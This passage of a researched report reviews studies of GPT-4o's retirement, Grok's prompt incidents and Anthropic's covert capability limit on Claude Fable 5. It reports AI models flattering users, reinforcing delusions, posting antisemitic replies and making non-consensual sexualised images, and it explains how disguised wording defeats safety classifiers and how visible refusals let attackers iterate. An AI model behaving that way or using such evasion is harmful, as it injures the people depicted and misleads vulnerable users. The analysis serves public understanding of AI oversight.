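The language of rights was more than three times as common in posts that described coercion, while the language of grief varied little. Lai concludes that the forced removal turned individual complaints into a claim of rights. This fits what psychologists call reactance, people's tendency to resist when someone openly takes away a freedom.

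The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive at best. Just over half of 31 posts is 16, and a few people may have written many of them, since the average account wrote almost four. The word lists also cover similar ideas. Someone who writes that OpenAI forced a model on her has come close to saying that she had a right to refuse it. Lai did not follow users over time, so the study shows that the two kinds of language appear together but not that one led to the other.

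The protest lasted much longer than that week. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify them. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o (a post could give two), 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the style or quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called for it to keep the model.

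Empathy was only one of several qualities that Wu counted as style, along with naturalness and an understanding of context, so a test of empathy covers only a small part of what the protesters said. Wu's percentages are provisional. So far one person has independently recoded 200 posts, checking only the reasons given, and agreed only moderately with the language models about which posts concerned style.

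### Japanese and English posts

The emphasis also differed between languages. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, and found expressions of emotional attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. English speakers posted more jokes, insults and criticism of the company. Naito attributes the difference to culture, citing research suggesting that people in Japan define themselves more through relationships and people in Western countries more through their independence.

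With 150 posts, the study can show a difference in this sample but not its cause. Naito found the posts by keyword, took over 90% of them from X, and did not adjust for users' age or how they used ChatGPT. The only other coder was GPT-5 Thinking, and Naito settled the 27 disagreements, which often involved sarcasm and memes in English or an ambiguous emotional tone in Japanese. Almost a third of the English posts were coded as "other" or unclassifiable. Some of their writers may have been just as attached to GPT-4o but expressed it as a joke.

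### A test of lost empathy

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six with an AI companion. The characters included someone with panic attacks, a lonely retiree who becomes dependent on the chatbot, and a 17-year-old who self-harms. The ten user messages in each conversation stayed the same whatever the model answered.

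The researchers sent these messages through the API to GPT-4o, o4-mini (a reasoning model from the generation in between) and GPT-5-mini (a small GPT-5 model). They ran every conversation five times with each model, which produced 210 conversations and 2,100 answers.

Another language model then scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking the earlier messages into account. Empathy meant recognising, acknowledging and reflecting the user's feelings. Crisis detection meant noticing signs of danger and responding appropriately. Advice safety meant avoiding harmful advice and leaving professional questions to professionals.

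| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |
| Reliability of information | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistent manner | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Appropriate boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |

*p* is the probability of differences at least this large if the models were alike. Keeman and Keeman used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all 210 conversations by average score and checks whether one model's conversations cluster near the top or the bottom. The test's result, *H*, is larger when the models' average ranks are further apart. With three models, *p* is about e^(−*H*/2). For empathy, *H* was 4.33, which gives the *p* of 0.115 in the table, above the usual limit of 0.05. *H* was 13.88 for crisis detection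 and 16.63 for advice safety.

The two models differed much more at particular moments than on average. When the 17-year-old began to talk about self-harm, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6, and in two of the five runs the model failed to recognise the crisis. GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8 in that conversation. With the user who had panic attacks, however, GPT-4o averaged 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini averaged 7.64.

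Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety for a loss of empathy. In their account, GPT-4o was cautious and missed crises, while its successor is alert to them but sometimes says too much. They suggest two reasons why users might have preferred GPT-4o. Its answers were uneven, so people may have remembered an occasional, unusually perceptive one. It also regularly told people to ask a doctor, which users may have experienced as care.

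### How far the test contradicts users

The results make a large fall in empathy unlikely, at least on this scale. The published averages and spreads give a rough 95% interval for GPT-5-mini's true average of 0.13 points below GPT-4o's to 0.33 above it, treating the conversations as independent. In the mental health conversations alone, the two newer models scored slightly higher than GPT-4o (8.92 and 8.91 against 8.80, *p* = 0.023), the opposite of what users claimed. But Keeman and Keeman go too far in calling the models' empathy "statistically identical", because failing to detect a difference does not prove there is none.

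It is less clear whether the scale measured what users meant. All three models had a median score of 9 out of 10, which left little room to distinguish a competent answer from a memorable one. Nobody had checked the scores against those of human clinicians, and Keeman and Keeman cite research in which apologetic wording swayed language models that were judging safety. The scoring software belongs to Keido Labs, which Michael Keeman founded and which stands to gain if developers decide they need such measurements. The paper discloses this interest.

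The system prompt may also have hidden a difference in warmth between the models. Keeman and Keeman told every model to be "warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations". If GPT-4o was warmer than its successors by default, this instruction could have made the successors just as warm.

Keeman and Keeman also did not test the products that most protesters were comparing. Those people had used GPT-4o in ChatGPT, with OpenAI's system prompt and their saved memories, and OpenAI had then moved them to full-sized GPT-5 models. The study may also have used a different version of GPT-4o. According to a user's list in *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, the plain API name "gpt-4o" points to the August 2024 version. If Keeman and Keeman used that name, they tested GPT-4o as it was before the 2025 updates that made it more flattering.

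Their explanation of users' feelings has even less support, since no users took part in the study. They suggest that GPT-4o's unevenness produced memorable moments of empathy, but they report no significant difference between the models in how much empathy scores varied, and o4-mini's scores varied more than GPT-4o's. They also suggest that the newer models felt indifferent because they gave advice more freely, but many people who complained about ChatGPT found the newer models too guarded. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it promised to work on "overly cautious or preachy responses".

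### What changed in ChatGPT itself

A second study came closer to what ChatGPT's users had experienced. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a trusting, easily led user in 14 conversations about subjects such as conspiracy theories, signs of mania and AI consciousness. Research assistants copied its messages by hand into ChatGPT, running each conversation for 20 turns with GPT-4o and again with GPT-5 Instant. The researchers also repeated the conversations through the API.

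Two assistants marked every instance of certain behaviours in the answers and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The table gives the average total per answer.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-5 in ChatGPT | GPT-4o through the API | GPT-5 through the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praising or flattering the user | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| Heightening the emotion or drama | 1.73 | 0.28 | 3.01 | 0.11 |
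| Reinforcing a delusion | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Contradicting the user | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.50 |

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 scored about half as high as GPT-4o for praise and about a sixth as high for heightening emotion. Someone who had enjoyed GPT-4o's enthusiasm could reasonably call its successor colder. Kirgis and colleagues note that their results agree with what users said about the two models, so users were probably right that ChatGPT's manner had changed. Neither study supports the further claim that the newer models were worse at recognising distress. GPT-4o was more emotional, but it was also more likely to reinforce delusions.

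The study had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the two assistants often disagreed about what counted as flattery. The simulated user in these conversations was also open to strange ideas. In conversations that explored an intellectual question, GPT-5 behaved much more like GPT-4o, so the difference between the models may have been smaller in ordinary chats.

GPT-4o scored about 40 times as high for suggesting outside help in ChatGPT as it did through the API. Keeman and Keeman used only the API, so their low crisis scores may understate how well GPT-4o handled crises in ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety router may explain part of the gap between the interfaces. If it switched models during the ChatGPT tests, some of the answers counted as GPT-4o's came from a newer model, and the two models differed more than the table shows.

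GPT-5 was also changing. In mid-August 2025, Samuel Paech, a co-author of the study by Kirgis and colleagues, had sent the same 14 opening messages to the model's ChatGPT version through the API for his earlier SpiralBench test. Harmful behaviours then outweighed protective ones by about ten to one. In early October, the team found roughly the reverse under the same model name. The timing fits OpenAI's retraining of the default model on 3 October. A user who complained about GPT-5 in August and another who praised it in October could both have been right.

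### Tone, length and shared history

Keeman and Keeman mention in their introduction that users might have noticed tone, length and rhythm, but their scale did not isolate any of them. A model can acknowledge someone's sadness as well in two short sentences as in three rambling paragraphs, and the person may prefer the paragraphs.

Some users complained about these qualities. In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Diana (2025) wrote that stories became shorter after two or three exchanges and that their emotional tone and rhythm had flattened. Using a self-made scale, Diana rated the earlier writing 14 out of 14 and the later writing 4. GPT-4o was still available in the menu at the time, and other forum members disagreed about whether the router had caused the change. Users could easily have checked the complaint about length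 by repeating the same request and counting words, but nobody in the thread reported doing so.

Other complaints were about the quality of the models' work. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases one user who had asked for comments on fiction. According to the user, GPT-4o had picked up symbolism and irony without being asked, but GPT-5 responded as if it had read a story when it clearly had not. That user could be right even if both models scored the same for empathy.

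Scripted conversations also cannot test trust and a continuing relationship, the most common reason in Wu's data. Keeman and Keeman started each conversation from scratch, but many users had developed a rapport and a private language with GPT-4o and complained that GPT-5 had forgotten both. A patient whose therapist retires may find the new one just as kind and still miss being known. These users could likewise experience the break in identity that researchers had studied at Replika, even if the new model was no less empathetic.

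A blind comparison would be a fairer test of the claim that the newer models were colder. Former GPT-4o users would read unlabelled answers from both models, some matched for length, and say which seemed warmer, while clinicians judged the same answers for safety. OpenAI closed chatgpt-4o-latest, the version that people wanted back, in February 2026, so outsiders can no longer generate new answers with it. They will also soon be unable to repeat Keeman and Keeman's study through the standard API, because OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5-mini on 11 December 2026 and the last fixed versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027.

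## Grok, 2025–2026: emergency changes to prompts and image editing

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. People can use it privately or tag it in a post on X, where it replies publicly. A bad instruction can therefore put offensive replies in front of people who never chose to use the chatbot. xAI hurriedly changed Grok three times between May 2025 and January 2026, twice by correcting its instructions and once by restricting what it could do with images.

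### An instruction about South Africa

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When a user asked it to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, it discussed attacks on white farmers and an anti-apartheid song, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

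xAI issued a statement the next day, which VentureBeat reprinted. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt of Grok's X account, made at about 3:15 that morning. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had got around the company's review process. xAI did not name the person or quote the instruction. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, wrote that the company had blamed a "rogue employee", but in VentureBeat's account that phrase comes from one of Grok's own replies. A chatbot has no independent knowledge of who edited its prompt, so the reply is not evidence.

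xAI had explained an incident in February in much the same way. Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's chief engineer, said that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone. In a post quoted by Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Babuschkin added that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

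After the May incident, xAI began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share files and that keeps a dated record of each edit. It also promised to prevent unreviewed changes and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Two days later the company added several lines to the published prompt, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. They included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

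On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without provocation. xAI disabled the public account that day. The Decoder reported that xAI also removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt that night. For a time, Grok answered only with images.

xAI's apology a few days later blamed different instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of discarded instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. To find the cause, engineers ran ablations, experiments in which they take out parts of a system and see what changes. They identified three lines, which told Grok:

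- to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending politically correct people;
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer;
- to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

xAI said these lines led Grok to match the earlier posts in a thread that already contained hate speech, when it should have refused or answered responsibly. The company deleted all the restored instructions and turned the account back on.

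Commentators who relied on the published prompt had suspected other lines. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* argued that the instructions about media bias and political incorrectness had probably contributed. The timing favours xAI's explanation, because those lines appeared about 31 hours before the faulty code, and the worst posts came after the code. On 15 July, xAI also brought back a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, and The Decoder's account of that change mentions no second outbreak. But the published lines may have worsened the effect of those restored by the faulty code, and xAI did not release the results of its experiments.

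Some users preferred Grok as it had been on 8 July and called for the return of "MechaHitler". One complained that xAI had lobotomised it, a word Replika users had also used about their companions. A user's sense of loss after an update therefore does not show that the update was a mistake.

### One published change, before and after

Grok 4, a new model released that week, soon had a related problem when users asked for its surname and it answered "Hitler". xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and then extended the instruction, as Willison recorded:

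| Version | Instruction for questions about Grok itself |
|---|---|
| Before | "Avoid searching on X or web in these cases" |
| After | The same sentence, with "even when asked" added |

This edit gives readers details that would have been missing from an announcement that xAI had "fixed the surname problem". They can see exactly which words changed, in which order and for which version of Grok. The addition suggests that the first wording had failed when users explicitly asked for a search. It also shows a possible side effect, which is that Grok may now refuse users who ask it to find news coverage of its own failures.

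The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters tested the effect of changing Grok's instructions. They put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using published system prompts from different dates. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it answered that data associated the left with more violent incidents.

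By 11 July the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. With only 41 questions, some of these shifts may be chance. The reporters could also reproduce only what xAI had published, so their method would have missed the instructions that xAI blamed for the 8 July posts.

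### What the published prompts leave out

Willison searched the published history for the first of the three lines that xAI had blamed and did not find it. The record that xAI had created after the May incident was thus missing the most important instructions in the July incident. xAI updated the record by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. Until xAI does that, or lets an outsider check, readers have to trust that the text on GitHub matches what Grok receives.

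xAI did not publish all of Grok's prompts. A fault on Grok's website exposed instructions for its personas, including a therapist, a romantic companion and a character told to convince users of conspiracy theories (404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found five sets of prompts in xAI's repository in November 2025, but none for these personas. xAI still disclosed more than DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, because the institute found no published prompts for their leading models.

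A prompt also doesn't show how a model was trained. In July 2025 xAI added an instruction to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions before answering subjective questions, with a comment that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder, 2025). Readers can tell from the comment that the instruction is a stopgap, but they cannot see from the prompt when the retrained model arrives or what else the retraining changes. They cannot see classifiers either. On 8 July xAI said it had begun blocking hate speech before Grok could post it, but did not explain how.

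The record has also fallen out of date. In September 2026, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) updated other projects on its GitHub page, but the page still dated the last update to the prompts to 18 November 2025. It is unlikely that the company left its prompts unchanged for those ten months, since it had edited them several times in one week of July 2025.

### Quick to edit, hard to predict

After Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns (WUSF, 2025).

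Quick edits like this are also fragile, because the same sentence about tone applies to a thread about cooking and to one started by neo-Nazis. The May instruction concerned South Africa but affected an answer about baseball. Such a sentence takes minutes to write, but it has to be tested in many kinds of conversation, and a promise to fix something by morning leaves little time for that. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* notes that small changes to prompts can have highly unpredictable results.

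On 12 July Musk acknowledged the limits of editing the system prompt. He wrote that he had spent several hours on it, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative (2025)). He promised that the next underlying model would be better. In March 2026 X was again investigating racist and offensive posts by Grok, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026).

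### Fewer restrictions on political answers

xAI says that it wants Grok to be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". Musk has complained that its training data came from an internet "overrun with woke nonsense", TechCentral reported. There is a reasonable argument behind the aim. News organisations make mistakes, and a chatbot that avoids every unpopular claim will also withhold some true ones. The July instruction did require politically incorrect claims to be well substantiated.

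But in the New York Times test, a version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. xAI's edits therefore seem to have added a bias rather than removed one. The praise for Hitler in the 8 July posts was not a well-supported claim that an overcautious safeguard had suppressed, and it appeared in public, where the people it insulted could read it.

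### Sexualised pictures of real people

At the turn of 2026, users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and its account published the results on X. At the peak, this happened thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Some pictures showed minors. xAI already had a policy against sexualising children but had failed to enforce it.

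X's first response was to warn that users who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. It then restricted the tool in stages, which Nolan (2026) and DW describe:

| Date in January 2026 | Restriction | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 9th | Only paying subscribers could generate and edit images | Grok's account on X |
| 14th | No editing of pictures of real people in revealing clothing | Grok's account on X, for all users |
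| 14th | No generating pictures of real people in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing | Grok's account and the version built into X, but only in places where such pictures are illegal |

X argued that limiting the tool to subscribers would make abusers easier to hold accountable. That might deter some of them, but subscribers could still make pictures. The 14 January rule prohibited the editing itself. The last restriction depended on local law, whereas Luka had responded to a single Italian order by removing a feature from Replika worldwide.

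Regulators had stepped in before the second round of restrictions. The French government called the content "clearly illegal" on 2 January. The British communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). California's attorney general began an investigation, and several countries blocked Grok or started inquiries, according to LexisNexis. X's statement does not show which complaint, if any, was decisive.

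The restrictions did not cover every way of using Grok. On the evening of the announcement, reporters using a free account in the separate Grok app could still make revealing pictures of a person, according to *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses*, techyes' copy of a Verge article. The announcement had mentioned only Grok on X, so careful readers would have found no promise about the app.

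Nine journalists ran a larger test for Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok's public account produced fewer sexualised pictures than before, but the chatbot still made them, even when the journalists said that the person had not consented. According to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, the chatbot produced such pictures for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. Because the journalists chose requests that a safeguard should block, the figures show how often the safeguard failed but don't measure how common such pictures were. The same summary says that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

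The case for a limit is stronger for image editing than for political answers. An adult who wants a blunter chatbot mainly accepts a risk for herself, but the person in an edited photograph has not consented and cannot opt out. Legitimate users also lose little if the restriction covers only sexualised pictures of real people. Limiting all image tools to subscribers was less precise, because it also stopped non-subscribers from editing holiday photographs.

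In October 2026 Ofcom said it had finished gathering evidence and would now decide whether X had complied with its duties. Nine months after opening the case, it had not yet issued a provisional finding. During the investigation it had discovered that accounts without an age check could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X changed its service in response. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reported that the company had also tightened restrictions on the separate Grok service. Users in the UK could no longer view, generate or share pornography there, and companion characters could no longer hold sexually explicit conversations.

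## Claude Fable 5, 2026: hidden limits made visible, then tightened and loosened

xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on instructions that were missing from its public record. Anthropic did disclose that Claude Fable 5 had a hidden limit, but it did not tell users when their requests set it off. It released the model on 9 June 2026 and abandoned the hidden limit within two days. It then tightened the model's cybersecurity safeguards in July and loosened its biology safeguards in August.

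### A safeguard without a notice

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Flagged requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell users every time. It disclosed a fourth safeguard only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's tests and risks.

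This safeguard limited help with building leading language models, including work on pretraining pipelines (the systems that run the first and largest stage of a model's training), infrastructure for training a model across many computers, and the design of chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively, and the user would see no sign of this. On 10 June, Willison (2026) copied out the passage describing the safeguard, before Anthropic rewrote it. Jonathon Ready had already drawn attention to the passage in a post called *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

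Anthropic gave examples of how it could weaken an answer, without saying which methods it used:

- Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction that the user cannot see.
- Steering vectors are lists of numbers that software adds to the model's internal activity while it writes, to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of parameters and leaves the rest of the model alone. A developer can then switch the result on for selected requests.

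In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a review of the system card, Mowshowitz also quotes Anthropic as expecting "minimal behavioral impact" beyond the intended effect. Anthropic reports in the revised *System Card* (2026) that early prototypes of the safeguard had caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase the signs of distress, but this result does not show how the safeguard affected the quality of answers.

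### Where the reports disagreed

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* likewise reported that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests. Goldman (2026) instead described a deliberately weakened answer in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

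Goldman was right. The original system card ruled out a fallback to a different model, and in the revised one Anthropic calls the safeguard a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", meaning it altered the model while it was in use. A fallback to Opus 4.8 would at least have given users that model's normal answer, and anyone who checked would have seen its name. Even ChatGPT's safety router left a label on the finished answer.

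WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026) said the hidden limits targeted distillation, but Anthropic had listed distillation among the areas where its safeguards had a visible fallback. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested on X that Fable 5 would also limit its help with AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The system card did not name medical research as a target. Anthropic said its classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but it gave no error rate.

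Anthropic's reasons for the limit also varied. In the system card, it worried about speeding up developers whose systems posed similar risks without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe that risk was. It also said its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. After the backlash, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Anthropic also wanted to preserve the lead of the US and its allies in chips and the software that runs on them. The safety concern would justify limits on any developer with weak safeguards, the terms of service would justify limits on any competitor, and the national-security argument would justify limits only on certain countries.

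Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The figure it gave at launch, under 5% of sessions, refers to the visible classifiers. Many people on X claimed the true share was much higher than 0.03%, but users could not count the affected requests because they were not marked.

Even with an average this low, the effect on a few customers could still be large. If traffic means requests and the affected organisations send 1% of them, about 3% of those organisations' requests would get a weakened answer. If they send only 0.1%, the share would be about 30%.

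### Should a safeguard be secret?

Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard only when it reversed that decision, in a statement that Willison (2026) reprinted. People trying to get around a visible safeguard can see whether each attempt has worked, so they can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. The developer therefore has to make the classifier catch many different wordings, which takes time and also catches more harmless requests. Because a hidden safeguard gives no such signal, Anthropic could aim it at fewer requests and release the model sooner. Mowshowitz accepted this reasoning and thought that the hidden safeguard would have interfered less with users' answers than any alternative that met Anthropic's requirements.

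Secrecy makes probing harder but does not prevent it. A team that builds language models can run the code it receives and compare it with answers from other models or other accounts. The well-resourced developers that Anthropic was most worried about are probably also the best at running these checks.

Secrecy does the most harm to people whose requests the safeguard never affects. A programmer whose training code runs slowly would normally suspect a mistake, either hers or the model's. If she knows that Fable 5 sometimes weakens its answers, she also has to consider deliberate interference, which is very hard to rule out.

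Mowshowitz argued that a visible safeguard affecting 0.3% of requests, ten times Anthropic's estimate, would do less damage than a hidden one that made people worry about 3% of them. His percentages are illustrative, but counting only the affected requests understates the harm because people also worry about requests the safeguard didn't affect. Users also had earlier reasons for distrust. Goldman recalls that developers had complained earlier that year that unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it worse.

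Researchers objected that hidden weakening could distort their tests, WinBuzzer reported. To measure how much Fable 5 could speed up AI development, a laboratory has to send it the kind of requests that triggered the weakening. The laboratory would then record too low a score, and might conclude that the model was less capable and therefore less risky than it was.

When the fallback is visible, testers can at least count the trials it affects. Anthropic counted them for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard intervened and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the work.

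| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, including fallbacks | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

If the trials that switched models had been typical, combining 79.1% Mythos 5 results with 20.9% Opus 4.8 results would have given an average of 86.9%. Fable 5 scored lower, perhaps because the flagged tasks were harder than average or because changing models midway disrupted the work. Testers can investigate these explanations only if they know which trials switched. Testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) now handles these fallbacks and records the reason for a refusal.

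Secrecy also prevents users from correcting mistakes. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's account for developers on X, asked users to report requests that a safeguard had wrongly flagged, because their reports help the company tune its classifiers. Users cannot report mistakes they cannot see, so customers could not have challenged Anthropic's claim that invisible safeguards produce very few false positives.

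Mowshowitz points out that every AI company limits its models in ways users don't see, since training suppresses some kinds of answer without any notice. The comparison is fair for a model that never learned to write well about violence, but less so for Fable 5, which had the ability but whose answers to some requests were limited by Anthropic's software and presented as normal.

### The argument that visibility did not settle

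Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI research and let everyone else have access. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect said it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the episode strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a pretext for monopoly.

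Mowshowitz disagreed and thought it reasonable for a company to stop customers from using its product to build competing ones. Willison welcomed the visible safeguard but would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals altogether. AI developers could now see when the restriction applied, but they still could not use Fable 5 for the restricted work.

### Apology and refusal reasons

Anthropic announced the reversal on 10 June, the day after the release. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might experience more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. From that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. On 11 June Anthropic rewrote the relevant passages of the system card and added a note about the change. Mowshowitz gave the speed of the reversal an A+ but the explanation a B−, because he wanted to know more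 about how the mistake had happened.

The fallback is automatic in the Claude apps. In the API, Fable 5 refuses a flagged request by default, and the developer decides whether to try another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the reasons that a refusal can carry:

| Label | Kind of request |
|---|---|
| cyber | Could enable harm such as malware |
| bio | Could enable biological harm |
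| frontier_llm | Could help develop competing AI models |
| reasoning_extraction | Asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning |
| general_harms | Falls under another part of the usage policy |

Some refusals fit none of these categories and carry no reason. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger the frontier_llm label.

Developers can still overlook a switch. After a fallback, the API may send later messages in the same conversation straight to the other model for about an hour. The answers to those messages identify the model that wrote them but have no handoff marker, because no model refused the messages. A developer who counts only the markers will therefore undercount the answers from Opus.

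### The return in July

After the Amazon researchers' report, the government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in response. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier.

The Amazon researchers' prompts had led Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic called this routine defensive work because many weaker models found the same weaknesses and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The comparison supports Anthropic's description for the weaknesses in the report, but does not by itself show what the prompting technique would have achieved against harder targets.

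The new classifier's success rate of over 99% applies only to this one known method, and Anthropic did not say how many attempts it tested. It also gave no rate for the extra false positives in everyday coding, so outsiders cannot judge whether the benefit outweighs them.

Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, considered both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong and the technique exposed only routine work, there was little technical reason to accept more false positives. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the additional limits as part of an agreement with the government, which gave Anthropic a practical reason to accept them.

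### How the safety margin works

Even before the July classifier, Anthropic blocked some requests that it believed were harmless, because it wanted to block ambiguous requests about cybersecurity as well as harmful ones. For example, a request to search for weaknesses in a program is ambiguous because it could help a defender or an attacker.

If the classifier started blocking exactly where ambiguous requests begin, a small misjudgement could let one through. Anthropic therefore created the safety margin by moving the boundary further towards harmless requests.

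The margin also protects against disguised requests. In an invented example, every request has a danger score from 0 to 100, ambiguous requests start at 60, and clever wording can make a request look 15 points safer than it is. If the classifier blocks only requests that appear to score 60 or more, an attacker can disguise a 70 as a 55 and get an answer. Lowering the threshold to 45 blocks every request with a true score of 60 or more, even when it is disguised this way.

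In general, if the requests that should be blocked score *h* or higher and a disguise can lower a score by up to *d* points, the boundary must be at *h* − *d* or lower. The classifier then also blocks honest requests that score between *h* − *d* and *h*, here between 45 and 60. A wider margin stops more effective disguises but inconveniences more people. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than it gave any earlier Claude model, but any margin fails if someone finds a disguise that lowers the score by more than *d* points.

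Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request inside the margin, or occasionally an ambiguous one. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered the Amazon technique minor. On that view, the margin had worked because the technique had not reached the most dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic still blocked it. By the end of June, the company knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although it had reported at launch that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

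### Loosening the biology limits in August

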